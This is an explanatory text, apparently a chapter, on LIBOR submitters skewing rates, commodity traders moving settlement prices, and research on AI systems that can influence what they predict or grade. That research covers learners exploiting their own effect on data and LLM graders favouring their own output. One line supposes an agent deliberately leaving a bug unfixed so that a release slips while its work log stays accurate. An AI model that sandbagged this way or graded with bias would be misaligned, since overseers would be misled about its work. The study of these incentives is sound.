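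The Financial Services Authority checked whether the submitters complied by comparing Barclays' submission and its rank among the banks on the day of each request with those from the day before. Of 111 requests for dollar LIBOR, about 70% matched the bank's submission, 14% did not, and the rest were unclear. Of 42 EURIBOR requests, 86% matched. These figures are weaker evidence of compliance than they appear, because some submissions would have moved in the requested direction anyway and the regulator gave no comparison with days when nobody made a request. The messages are better evidence, and one submitter also told investigators that he had moved his numbers by one or two basis points to comply and would otherwise have submitted different ones.

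At Deutsche Bank, the person who submitted the bank's LIBOR rate sometimes had a financial stake in it. Michael Curtler, who supervised King and filled in for him as submitter, was also one of the bank's largest traders of dollar derivatives. He testified that he skewed submissions to suit his own positions. When other traders asked for help, he and King usually changed the submission by only half a basis point so that it wouldn't be obvious.

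A trader at one bank could do little to move EURIBOR, because its panel had at least 40 banks. With exactly 40, the calculation dropped the six highest and six lowest submissions and averaged the other 28, so a 4-point lie moved the rate by only a seventh of a point. This may be why 56 of the 63 known requests from Barclays' traders to traders at other banks concerned EURIBOR. After 19 March 2007, another day when many futures settled, one Barclays trader told a trader at another bank that "the trick is you must not do this alone". He had spent months preparing for that day. He planned a position that would gain from a low three-month rate, then asked traders at three other panel banks, including that one, to get their submitters to go low.

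Submitters at different banks also dealt with each other directly. In 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, settled with Rabobank after finding that its yen submitter had colluded with the one at Lloyds TSB. It settled with Lloyds the next year. Brokers could also distort the rate, because submitters relied on them to learn what other banks were paying. A broker who misled several submitters could change several banks' submissions at once, even if the submitters were honest. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Charges ICAP Europe Limited with Manipulation of Yen LIBOR* summarises an order against one brokerage, whose staff spread false information about yen borrowing rates for more than four years and tried to move yen LIBOR for a trader at the bank UBS.

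### A bank that wanted to look sound

Barclays' second reason for misreporting was to avoid bad publicity. The association published each bank's submissions under its name, and during the crisis people read a high rate as a sign that other banks were afraid to lend to that bank. In September 2007, Bloomberg noted Barclays' high submissions in an article and asked what was wrong at the bank. Senior managers worried about the publicity, and managers below them told the submitters to submit lower rates.

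On 29 November 2007, the submitter planned to submit 5.50% for one-month dollars, when the market offer Barclays could see was 5.60%. His managers overruled him on a conference call because 5.50% would have been 20 basis points above the next-highest bank, and Barclays submitted 5.30%. In March 2008, after the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns, managers told the submitters to match what other banks were submitting. From one working day to the next, Barclays cut its one-month submission by 23 basis points, its six-month submission by 33 and its twelve-month submission by 46. The dollar submitter objected to such instructions. According to the CFTC (2012), he wrote to his supervisor in October 2008 that he would bring his numbers into line "reluctantly, gradually and artificially".

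Barclays' stake here was in its own submission rather than in LIBOR. The CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Sections 6(c) and 6(d)* (2012) notes in a footnote that the regulator found no evidence that Barclays made these cuts to move the published rate. Trimming and averaging reduce a bank's influence over LIBOR, but they did nothing to discourage these cuts because Barclays had complete control over its submission, which was the number journalists were reading.

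If a bank with one of the four highest answers lowers it but stays among the four highest, the LIBOR average doesn't change. The average can fall, however, if several banks lower their answers. Barclays believed that other banks were already submitting numbers that were too low, and its own usually remained among the highest even after it cut them. A bank that copies the others also adds no information about its own borrowing costs. If every bank did this, LIBOR could stay well below the real cost of borrowing without any bank standing out.

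These cuts were much larger than the favours for traders and always went in the same direction. The traders' requests depended on their positions that day, so they might ask for a high rate one week and a low one the next. An outsider who could see the submissions but not the positions was unlikely to spot the pattern.

### Looking for manipulation in the data

The first statistical studies had only public data. Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues (2012), in *Libor Manipulation?*, examined one-month dollar LIBOR from 2007 to early 2008, after the *Wall Street Journal* suggested that banks were understating their borrowing costs. They compared LIBOR with other short-term interest rates, and each bank's submissions with its size and the price of insurance against its default. They found some odd patterns in the individual submissions, but concluded that the evidence was inconsistent with material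 manipulation of the rate itself.

The regulators' findings are more compatible with this than they seem. Both regulators described attempts to manipulate LIBOR but didn't measure how far it had moved. A push of half a basis point, up on some days and down on others, also wouldn't show up in a comparison of LIBOR with Treasury bill yields, because the two can differ by many times that amount for ordinary reasons.

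Snider and Youle (2010), in *Does the LIBOR Reflect Banks' Borrowing Costs?*, looked for a pattern that the trimming rule should produce. A bank that wants a lower LIBOR gains by lowering its submission until it reaches the bottom of the middle eight. Going further gains nothing and looks more suspicious. Banks with positions that depend on LIBOR should therefore bunch around the cut-off, and Snider and Youle found that dollar submissions did. They also found that one bank could submit a lower rate than another for dollars but a higher one for yen. This is hard to explain by the two banks' relative chances of failing, or by a wish to look sound, which a bank would have in every currency.

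Neither test used the banks' actual positions, which were secret. *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement* (Gandhi, Golez and colleagues, 2019) instead estimated each bank's exposure from how its share price responded to changes in LIBOR. It found that banks' submissions from 2001 to 2012 were skewed in the direction that would benefit them, more strongly at banks that regulators later punished. It also found weaker evidence that banks lowered their submissions to look creditworthy in bad times. The pattern disappeared at all the banks after the investigation of Barclays became serious in 2010.

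That is good but not conclusive evidence that enforcement worked. Short-term interest rates were close to zero in several currencies by then, which left less room to move them. Share prices are also only a rough measure of what a trading desk stood to gain on a particular morning. But errors of that sort would be unlikely to make the banks that regulators later punished look worse than the others.

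### When is an opinion false?

Unlike the economists, prosecutors had messages in which traders asked for particular numbers and submitters agreed, but they still struggled to win convictions. Britain's Serious Fraud Office prosecuted 20 people over LIBOR and EURIBOR. Two pleaded guilty, and juries convicted seven and acquitted 11.

In the United States, a jury convicted Connolly and a London colleague, Gavin Black, of fraud in 2018. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit overturned the convictions in 2022 because the prosecution had not proved that any submission was false. Deutsche Bank had to submit the rate at which it *could* borrow, so a submission was true if the bank could have requested, received and accepted a loan at that rate, whatever its motive for submitting it. No witness had testified that the bank could not have done so.

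The prosecutors had argued that there was one true number each day, the one in King's spreadsheet before a trader had it changed. But King adjusted the spreadsheet by hand even when no trader had asked him to, and loans of different sizes carried different rates. The court also noted that the instructions barred banks from consulting each other's submissions but not from considering their own positions. Traders were not banned from trying to influence submitters until 2013.

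British courts had taken the opposite approach. Tom Hayes traded yen derivatives at UBS and then Citigroup, and a jury convicted him in 2015 of conspiring to rig yen LIBOR. He received 14 years in prison, later reduced to 11. He admitted asking for high or low submissions, but said he only wanted submitters to choose the number that suited him from a range of honest ones. The trial judge told the jury that if a submitter took any account of trading advantage, the answer was not genuine as a matter of law, even if the submitter would have given the same number anyway. This left Hayes with almost no defence. In 2019, a jury convicted Carlo Palombo, a Barclays trader, over EURIBOR after similar directions from the judge.

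The UK Supreme Court quashed both convictions in 2025. It held that a submission stated the submitter's opinion and was false if he didn't hold that opinion. Whether he held it is a question of fact for the jury. A motive to lie can help persuade a jury that he lied, but it doesn't make his statement false. The judges added that there was ample evidence for a properly directed jury to convict either man.

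The British judges also objected that the American test, taken literally, means an inflated answer can never be false, because a bank can always borrow at more than the market rate. The American judges had partly anticipated this by distinguishing rates that a bank would ask for and accept from inflated rates that it could pay only to its own detriment. The British objection about low answers is harder to rebut, because when nobody is lending, it is almost impossible to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a bank could not have borrowed a little more cheaply.

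The Barclays submitter who moved his numbers by one or two basis points thought Barclays could still have raised money at the rates he gave. If he was right, his answers were true under the American test, but a British jury could find them false because he would have given different numbers if nobody had asked him to move them.

Both tests allow bias within the range of rates a submitter honestly considers plausible. Suppose a submitter can't tell whether the rate is 2.50% or 2.53%, and always chooses the one that earns the bank more. If the answer stays in the middle eight, the choice moves LIBOR by three eighths of a basis point, which is worth $93,750 on the $10 billion contract. None of the answers has to be false, but over a year they would follow the bank's positions. A study like the one by Gandhi and colleagues might detect this pattern, but it couldn't show that any particular answer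 was a lie.

Verstein (2015) had already argued in *Benchmark Manipulation* that the definition of manipulation should not include fraud, since much manipulation involves none. A British offence created in 2012 covers false or misleading statements made in setting a benchmark. Prosecutors don't need to prove a conspiracy, but they must still show that the statement was false or misleading. After the Supreme Court's ruling, the Serious Fraud Office announced that some other benchmark convictions were potentially unsafe, as Dalling and Kell (2025) report in *UK Supreme Court Decision in R v Hayes/Palombo*.

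Regulators had an easier task than prosecutors. The Financial Services Authority fined Barclays £59.5 million for failing to observe proper standards of market conduct. For the trader requests, it only had to show that the bank had taken its own positions into account, even if someone might honestly have submitted the same number. The CFTC imposed a further $200 million penalty, and the bank agreed to pay the US Justice Department $160 million.

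Anyone who oversees an AI grader faces the same choice between proving that an answer is false and proving that a stake influenced it. If work could fairly receive 7 or 8 out of 10, it may be impossible to show that 8 is false. It may be quite easy to show that the grader would have given 7 without the stake, because an overseer can remove the stake and ask again. Gupta and colleagues did much the same when they added and removed a sentence about consequences. No one could repeat a banker's LIBOR submission with the stake removed. The nearest equivalent was a message like the one from the Barclays submitter, who wrote down both the number he was giving and the number he should have given.

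### From opinions to transactions

The CFTC's settlement required Barclays to give its own transactions the most weight in its submissions, to keep traders from improperly influencing submitters, and to keep records of how it chose its numbers. Britain's government meanwhile asked Martin Wheatley, a senior official at the Financial Services Authority, to review LIBOR as a whole. The Wheatley Review reported in September 2012 and recommended repairing LIBOR rather than replacing it. Its main proposals were:

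- A new administrator should take over from the British Bankers' Association, under the supervision of a regulator. (General rules for administrators come later in the report.)
- Banks should be able to support their submissions with records of real transactions.
- The number of published rates should fall from 150 to 20, since there was too little lending behind many of them.
- Individual banks' submissions should stay private for three months.

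The last proposal, to publish individual submissions only after three months, addressed banks' wish to look sound. A three-month-old submission is weak evidence of whether a bank is in trouble today, so the bank has less reason to misstate it. The delay doesn't remove traders' incentive to influence submissions, because their positions pay out based on the average, however long the individual submissions stay secret. It also makes it harder for outsiders to notice a strange submission promptly.

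A new administrator took over LIBOR in 2014, but banks still made few of the loans that the rate was meant to reflect. In 2017 Andrew Bailey, then head of the Financial Conduct Authority (the successor to the Financial Services Authority), said that for one combination of currency and loan length, the panel banks had made a total of only 15 qualifying loans in 2016, though they submitted a rate for it every working day. Many banks no longer wanted the legal risk of giving opinions about a market in which they hardly traded. Bailey announced that the regulator would stop persuading or compelling them to submit rates after 2021. Most LIBOR panels closed at the end of that year, and the dollar panel closed in June 2023. A few rates continued until September 2024, calculated by formula without bank submissions.

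The main replacement for dollar LIBOR is SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York computes it from overnight loans secured by US government bonds, which amount to more than a trillion dollars a day. Sterling contracts moved to SONIA, which the Bank of England computes from unsecured overnight loans. Neither rate requires a bank to estimate the rate at which it could borrow, so a submitter can't help a trader by choosing the convenient end of a range.

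The new rates also measure something different. LIBOR covered loans of up to a year and rose when banks looked likely to fail. SOFR covers overnight loans secured by government bonds, so it reflects little of the risk that a bank will fail. A lender whose own borrowing costs jump in a crisis can no longer count on the benchmark to rise with them. LIBOR was useful partly because it included the risk of lending to a bank for a period such as three months, but this also made it hard to check, because that risk has to be estimated when nobody is making such loans.

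When a benchmark is based on transactions instead of opinions, traders still hold positions that gain or lose value as it moves. To move SOFR, a trader has to borrow or lend enough real money to affect a very large market. Many commodity benchmarks also use real trades, but in markets small enough for one firm to move.

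## Trading to move a settlement price: the commodity cases

In *settlement trading*, a trader buys or sells a good to move the price that settles another contract. Unlike a bank that wanted to move LIBOR, the trader doesn't submit a number whose honesty can be questioned. The trades are real, both sides report them correctly, and the exchange averages them correctly, so an auditor could check every entry and find no mistake. An agent that leaves a blocking bug until July so that a release misses its date can likewise keep a completely accurate work log.

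Checking the data therefore doesn't help, so regulators have to show why the trader traded. They managed this in some cases but not others.

### Optiver and the last two minutes

In March 2007 the New York Mercantile Exchange set each day's settlement price for oil futures at the volume-weighted average price of trades made between 2:28 and 2:30 p.m. Optiver, a Dutch trading firm, held large positions in *trade-at-settlement* contracts. The buyer of such a contract agrees during the day to buy futures at that afternoon's settlement price, plus or minus a small negotiated difference. This suits someone who needs to buy that day and wants the official price without having to choose when to trade.

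The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties*, filed in July 2008, describes what Optiver allegedly did next. Suppose it had bought 1,000 gasoline contracts at settlement. It would pay the settlement price for them, so it wanted that price to be low. From 2:25 it would sell 1,000 ordinary futures, perhaps 250 before 2:28 and the other 750 during the two minutes that counted. If those 750 sales made up much of the trading, their average price would be close to the settlement price, and they would cancel out 750 of the contracts it had bought. The profit came from the first 250. Each contract covers 42,000 gallons, so if the settlement price ended up one cent a gallon below the price of those early sales, Optiver would make

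$$250 \times 42{,}000 \times \$0.01 = \$105{,}000$$

The later sales earned nothing themselves, but they pushed the price down. Christopher Dowson, Optiver's head of trading in Chicago, wrote in an email on 2 March that the early trades made the profit, while the trades during the close cost money and were there "to force the market down".

Optiver's trades at the end of the day almost exactly offset its position, but it traded about a quarter of the total a few minutes early, which gave it a stake in the settlement price. Kyle's harmless trader is otherwise much like Optiver but has no such stake, because it matches every contract with a trade at the settlement price.

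Optiver had more influence on prices when other people traded less. Dowson told a colleague that the good money came from products in which only 300 or 400 futures normally changed hands during the two minutes. He thought 1,000 contracts were enough to move the price of gasoline, but that crude oil would take about 5,000. Crude prices became easier to move just before a contract expired, when there was less trading. He considered 200 gasoline contracts the worst position to have, because Optiver would still have to trade out of it but couldn't move the price by doing so.

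The CFTC alleged 19 attempts that month, five of them successful, and profits of more than $1 million. In a recorded call on 16 March, the traders put the total at about $2 million. Under the Southern District of New York's *Final Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty and Other Relief* (2012), the defendants paid a $13 million penalty and Optiver gave up a further $1 million, without admitting or denying the allegations. Dowson and two other executives accepted trading bans of eight, four and two years. Optiver also agreed to a two-year ban on trading the three oil products during the closing period and the three minutes before it, the same five minutes in which it had allegedly pushed the price.

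### Why these contracts created an opening

It is hard to profit by pushing a price, because buying raises it and selling again lowers it by about as much. *Derived Pricing* (Pirrong, 2019) explains how traders can use trade-at-settlement contracts to avoid this problem. A manipulator needs one market where its trades hardly move the price and another where they do, and these contracts provide the first. Pirrong was an expert witness for plaintiffs who sued Optiver.

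Suppose a trader learns at 10 a.m. that a refinery has shut down, and the news will be public by noon. Buying at that afternoon's settlement price is useless to her, because the price will already reflect the news. Traders with short-lived information therefore avoid trade-at-settlement contracts. Dealers know this, so they don't raise their price when someone wants to buy a large amount. Optiver could therefore build a large position in the morning without driving up the price it paid.

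The contracts also make the ordinary futures market easier to push. Traders who have no special information and can wait until the close move to trade-at-settlement, where trading costs them less. Those who remain are more likely to know something, so each trade moves the price further. If a share ρ of the uninformed trading leaves, Pirrong's formulas imply that the effect of a trade on the futures price is multiplied by

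$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}$$

If three quarters of uninformed trading leaves the market, each remaining trade moves the price twice as far. Uninformed traders as a group still benefit, since their total trading costs fall by half before any losses to manipulation. Informed traders avoid the contracts, which makes the contracts both useful and open to manipulation. In the model, the manipulator's gains come from other users of the contracts, who keep using them because the alternative is still more expensive.

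Pirrong also found that prices on the days in question usually moved in the direction of Optiver's trades, and that most of the change was still there 15 minutes after Optiver stopped. Its trades in futures for April delivery were also associated with changes in the May, June and July prices, and its gasoline trades with changes in heating oil prices. This fits the theory, because other traders couldn't tell whether a large seller knew something they didn't. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Pirrong had only one month of data and had to separate the effects of trading in three related products.

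Dowson had noticed that prices did not reverse and took this as a good sign. On a call about whether the strategy was manipulation, he said one might expect an artificial price to fall back afterwards, but prices tended to keep moving the same way, as if the buying pressure were genuine. If Pirrong is right, successful manipulation would produce this same pattern, and a regulator who looked only for prices that jump at the close and then fall back would miss it.

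### BP and the hurricane

The second case concerns the gas benchmark at the Houston Ship Channel. Zhang found that contracts tied to this benchmark covered more than 50 times as much gas as the trades that set it. In September 2008, BP's Texas traders held a position that gained value as Houston gas prices fell further below those at Henry Hub, the main trading point in Louisiana. Hurricane Ike then hit Texas and Houston prices collapsed. BP made a large profit and stood to make more if the price gap lasted.

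BP's position paid out on a daily index of Houston gas prices. According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate gas sales, BP kept the index low by selling large amounts of physical gas. Its traders bought gas at Katy, about 30 miles away, sent it through a pipeline on which BP had spare capacity, and sold it in Houston, even at a loss. FERC compared the period from 18 September to 30 November with the earlier part of the year and found that BP had begun to sell more gas at Houston, earlier in the day and at lower prices, and to ship more gas there when shipping was unprofitable.

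BP denied manipulating the market and appealed. In *BP America v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2022), Judge E. Grady Jolly pointed out that the scheme only required BP to delay the market's return to normal, which regulators would have noticed less easily than a sudden change in price. Houston prices would appear to recover slowly after a hurricane, as they might have done without BP's trades.

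FERC learned of the scheme largely because of a job assessment. During the assessment, on 5 November, a junior trader named Clayton Luskie described the team's strategy to a senior BP manager, who worried that it could look like manipulation. Luskie then called a senior colleague on a recorded line and asked how to explain the shipments so they didn't sound like an attempt to move the index. The colleague paused for fifteen seconds, then replied, "Most of the time we ship economically."

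In 2016 FERC fined BP $20.16 million and ordered it to hand over $207,169 in unjust profits. The appeals court upheld the finding of manipulation but held that FERC had authority only over interstate gas, which left 18 transactions under its authority. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2023) ended the case with a penalty of $10.75 million. It also notes that the court's approval did not cover FERC's calculation of the profits, so the size of the gain is unsettled even after a 15-year case.

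### What makes a price artificial?

If every trade was real, it isn't obvious what BP did wrong. *The Intersection of Market Manipulation Law and Monopolization Under the Sherman Act* (Ledgerwood, Keyte and colleagues, 2019) explains that American law has two kinds of rule for such cases. FERC's rule follows securities fraud law and requires a fraudulent scheme and an intent to deceive, but FERC does not have to prove that the price moved. A real trade can count as fraud on the theory that trades give other people information about supply and demand. Someone who sells gas at a deliberate loss gives the impression that gas is plentiful, which can mislead other traders even though the sale is genuine.

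The other rule, which the CFTC has had since the 1970s, forbids creating an *artificial price*, one that does not reflect the legitimate forces of supply and demand. The CFTC has to prove that the trader could influence the price, that the price was artificial, that the trader made it artificial, and that the trader intended to. It tried to prove this against DRW, a Chicago trading firm run by Donald Wilson.

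In 2011, DRW held futures on interest-rate swaps, which are contracts to exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones. Its position gained value when the futures' daily settlement price rose. The futures rarely traded, so the exchange set the settlement price partly from bids, including unaccepted ones. When there were no bids, it relied on the rates for ordinary swaps. DRW placed bids above those rates during the minutes the exchange used to set the price, and the settlement price rose. The CFTC estimated that DRW gained at least $20 million.

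DRW had a stake in the settlement price and could influence it, and Wilson admitted wanting to move it. But DRW also argued that the usual settlement price was wrong. Suppose interest rates are at 3% and are equally likely to rise or fall by a point. If they rise, the holder of the futures receives $1 million immediately and can lend it at 4%, earning $40,000 over the next year. If they fall, the holder pays $1 million immediately and can borrow it at 2%, paying $20,000 in interest over the year. The average gain is $10,000. Under an ordinary swap, whoever received the cash had to pay interest on it, which removed this advantage. The futures were therefore worth more than ordinary swaps, and a settlement price copied from ordinary swaps was too low.

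Judge Richard Sullivan ruled for DRW in 2018. According to a summary by the law firm Skadden (2018), he rejected the CFTC's argument that trading intended to influence a price is illegitimate in itself and makes the price artificial by definition, and he found that DRW's trading had a legitimate economic rationale. Under the CFTC's theory, proving intent would also have proved that the price was artificial, so artificiality would not have been a separate requirement. DRW bid less than it thought the futures were worth, so it would have been pleased if somebody had accepted its bids. Anyone who thought the bids were too high could have sold to DRW and profited from its mistake.

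This suggests separating manipulation from honest disagreement by asking whether the order would have made sense to a trader without the position. BP's loss-making shipments would not have made sense to such a trader, and neither would Optiver's trades during the close, if Dowson was right that they cost money. DRW's bids would have made sense if its argument about the futures was sound. The test is close to Zhang's definition, which counts as manipulation only the part of a bid that exists because the trader holds contracts.

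DRW doesn't pass Zhang's version of the test perfectly. Its position gave it a strong reason to bid during the settlement period in particular, and it might have bid less often without that position. The ruling allows a position to affect how hard a trader pushes for a price, as long as the trader would willingly trade at that price. Someone who profits from a high price can also easily believe that a high price is correct. DRW's belief was credible because outsiders could check the arithmetic, but a trader with only a hunch that gas was too cheap would be much harder to distinguish from a manipulator.

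Lawyers disagreed mainly about how far the ruling reaches. Skadden notes that it conflicts with several cases the CFTC had settled, which treated intent to move a settlement price as enough for manipulation even when the trades also served as a hedge. Goelman (2019), in *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove*, thought the ruling would make manipulation cases even harder for the CFTC to win. But after the 2008 financial crisis, Congress also gave the CFTC a fraud-based rule like FERC's, and Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC v. Wilson* (2018) considers it unclear how the decision applies to that rule.

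### Innocent reasons to trade near settlement

Most people who trade heavily just before a settlement price is set are not trying to move it. Their usual reasons for trading leave different evidence than an attempt to move the price would.

| Reason | Why the trader needs that moment | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | A contract pays the settlement price, so trading at that price cancels the risk | Trades match the contracts in size and are spread over the whole period | The trader starts early, or picks positions for their power to move the price |
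| Index rebalancing | A fund has promised to match an index that uses closing prices | Published changes to the index fix what the fund must buy and how much | The fund also holds contracts that gain from the price change |
| Client orders | A bank has promised its client the benchmark price | A dated order, of the right size, from before the trades | The bank traded for itself first, or traded more than the client ordered |

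Optiver offered the first explanation when the exchange asked about its trading in late March 2007. Its chief executive said the firm was making markets in trade-at-settlement contracts, earning the gap between its buying and selling prices, and hedging as well as it could. Many firms do this. But according to the CFTC, Dowson had reported on 9 March that Optiver had made $256,000 from the contracts, only $30,000 of it from that gap. He and a colleague had also rehearsed an innocent explanation, which Dowson called a "fairy story", on a recorded line.

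Some of the evidence came from the traders' strategy rather than their choice of words. They discussed whether to hold opposite positions in related products, which would reduce their risk, or positions in the same direction, which would give them more power over prices. On 16 March they took the same direction in crude oil and gasoline. They also agreed to cut back the early trades on days when they couldn't move the price. A firm that only wanted to hedge would normally prefer less risk, and would have just as much to hedge on days when it couldn't move the price.

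Ledgerwood and Verlinda, in *Derivatives' Roles in Manipulation*, propose a test based on money instead. It compares what the trader lost on the trades that moved the price with what the trader's contracts gained from the move. If the contracts gained no more than the trades lost, they worked as a hedge, but if they gained more, the trader may have bought them to profit from manipulation. The wheat dealer who overpaid $25,000 for wheat and gained $50,000 on her contracts fails this test. She would have passed if she had bought a tonne for every contract.

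They warn that this test can't settle every case. A firm might buy contracts to hedge a large purchase and then need less of the good than it expected. It would then have more contracts than it needed and look like a manipulator through no fault of its own, so the regulator would again have to ask what the firm intended. The test also requires an estimate of how far the trades moved the price, which is difficult when, as at Houston, nobody knows what the price would otherwise have been.

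### The cases nobody found

The known cases probably overrepresent careless traders, and they can't show how common settlement trading is. BP's traders went unnoticed until a junior colleague talked about the strategy at an assessment. Optiver recorded its own traders saying that they wanted to "bully" the market, and stopped recording its phone lines in April 2007, soon after the exchange began asking questions. A firm that made the same trades but talked about them less, or traded when a hurricane could explain the price moves, might never have appeared in a court record.

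Firms often settle manipulation charges before a court has tested the evidence, so these cases are a poor guide to what counts as manipulation. FX News Group's *Commodities house Trafigura hit with $55 million CFTC fine* reports that Trafigura, a commodities trader, settled CFTC charges seven years after the conduct at issue, which included allegedly manipulating a fuel oil benchmark in February 2017 to benefit its futures and swaps. The fine also covered two other violations, so it doesn't show how much the manipulation earned or what penalty it would have brought alone.

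Penalties are large compared with the gains regulators estimate, but whether they deter anyone depends on how often manipulators are caught. If Optiver made $1 million and paid $14 million under the 2012 order, the same scheme would lose money on average only if regulators caught more than one in 14 of the firms that tried it. Optiver also paid $16.7 million to settle a private lawsuit, according to Pirrong, which lowers the threshold to about one in 31. Nobody knows whether regulators catch more or fewer than that.

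## What AI systems do when they predict or grade what they can affect

Optiver's traders worked out what pushing down an oil price would earn them and discussed it on recorded lines. An AI system may respond to an incentive without any such calculation, because training can strengthen whatever behaviour happened to be rewarded. To show that a system responds to such an incentive, an experimenter has to establish that the system has a stake in the settled quantity, that it can influence that quantity, and that its behaviour changes because it has both the stake and the influence.

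Many experiments cover only part of this. A model that grades its own essays generously completely controls the grades, but if nothing depends on them, it has no stake in them, so the generous grades need another explanation.

### Learners that change their own data

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reported an early set of tests. Its main example is a news recommender that developers score on how well it predicts clicks. The developers want it to raise its score only by learning what its users like, but it can also do so by driving away the users who are hard to predict.

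An incentive like this can exist without affecting anything, because many training methods never connect a prediction with its later consequences. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive *hidden*. They asked whether changing the training method could reveal it, even if the score stayed the same.

Researchers built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests. In one, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. That guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but makes the next round easier.

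In the other test, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point in the next round. Krueger and colleagues set the training to count only the current reward, so the agent should learn to defect. An agent that learns to cooperate is responding to its effect on future rewards, which the training was meant to exclude.

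Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. The failures came when the researchers added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In the round when the learners are compared, one that has been cooperating earns 0 and one that has been defecting earns −0.5, so the cooperator is more likely to be copied. Larger populations failed more often because they were more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner.

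Even a method with no such copying could fail. *Q-learning* estimates the value of each action from past rewards, and here it was set to ignore the future. Because the agent usually repeated its last move, it mostly got high rewards when it cooperated after cooperating and low rewards when it defected after defecting. This made defecting look worse than it was. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time.

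Krueger and colleagues then tried *context swapping*. Each learner moves to a different copy of the environment after every step, so the benefit of its cooperation goes to the next learner in the copy it left. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in some cases with ten learners and a comparison after every step.

The method didn't work well in a simulated news service where showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Adding population-based training made predictions more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests a learner has to be fairly good at its task before it can exploit its effect on users.

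The agent in the game was a single adjustable number, so it couldn't have planned anything. Selection alone produced behaviour that looked like investment in the future. This is good evidence that an incentive can shape a learner through training, but it doesn't show how often this happens in language models, which learn from far more complicated data.

### Graders that favour their own work

Language models often grade text that they or similar models have written. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. They had each of several models write a new opening summary for every résumé, then choose between its own summary and the human one.

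After statistical adjustment for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, the larger models showed a self-preference of 67 to 82%. Each figure is the gap between two selection rates, so GPT-4o's 82% means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9%. In simulated hiring rounds, applicants whose summaries came from the grading model were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than applicants with human-written ones.

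The gaps were much smaller when the competing summary came from another model. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12 points over GPT-4o's and by 15.5 over Llama 3.3's. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, and Llama showed little preference either way. When the researchers used human judgments of quality instead of the statistical adjustment, none of the three models significantly preferred its own summaries to another model's.

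So the large figures may mostly reflect a preference for machine-written prose. In the main experiment, every pair included a summary by the grading model. Having GPT-4o choose between DeepSeek's summaries and human ones would have helped to separate a preference for its own writing from a preference for similar writing by other models.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, measured self-preference in a way that allows for both quality and general leniency. Nine models answered 596 prompts and graded one another's answers, and three people rated each answer too. Leaving out some smaller adjustments, the method fits this equation to the grades from each model *j*:

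$$\text{grade} = a_j + b_j \times \text{human score} + \gamma_j \times \text{own} + \lambda \times \text{family}$$

Here *a* measures how lenient the grader is and *b* how closely it follows the human scores. "Own" is 1 if the grader wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a different model from the same family wrote it. So *γ* is the bonus a model gives its own answer over an equally good one from an unrelated model.

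GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave themselves a bonus of roughly 0.02. This is small, but average grades mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, so it could change which of the two models came out ahead. GPT and Claude models also favoured other members of their own families, while Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. If the human raters missed a real difference in quality, the method would count that difference as bias.

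*OPOR-Bench* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found almost no self-preference. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o graded reports that five models, including themselves, had written about public reactions to disasters and other crises. On a five-point scale, DeepSeek-V3 scored its own reports 0.03 points above the others on average, and GPT-4o scored its own 0.02 points below.

Those averages don't account for quality, but the two graders' scores can be checked against each other. DeepSeek scored its own reports 0.06 points higher than GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o also scored DeepSeek's reports higher than its own, by 0.02 points. Both graders ranked the five models in the same order, with Gemini 2.5 Pro first. They differed far more in leniency, with DeepSeek scoring the same reports an average of 0.40 points higher than GPT-4o did.

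The results from hiring and from crisis reports contradict each other less than they appear to. A grader that scores its own summary 8.1 and the human one 8.0 will choose its own every time, so a difference of a tenth of a point produces a self-preference of 100%. Forced choices are good at detecting a consistent preference but give little information about its size. In hiring, though, even a small consistent preference may be enough to keep someone off the shortlist.

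### Why familiarity can look like self-interest

A language model usually assigns a high probability to text that resembles its own writing. Spiliopoulou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that graders tend to give higher marks to text they find more predictable. A model may therefore favour its own answers because they are written in the style it predicts for good answers. It doesn't have to recognise the answers as its own, and it would equally favour another writer's answers in the same style.

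This could also explain why models favour their own families, since related models often share training data and habits of style. That favouritism is harder to explain if graders prefer their own work because they recognise it. Xu and colleagues support the recognition explanation, partly because telling models to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote a summary reduced Llama's self-preference from 79% to 30% and GPT-4o's from 82% to 61%. But the same instruction told them to focus on the quality of the content, which might also have made them pay less attention to style.

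*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by having models select story elements instead of writing. Ten models each chose sets of 20 elements from the same list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, so none of the wording was their own. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

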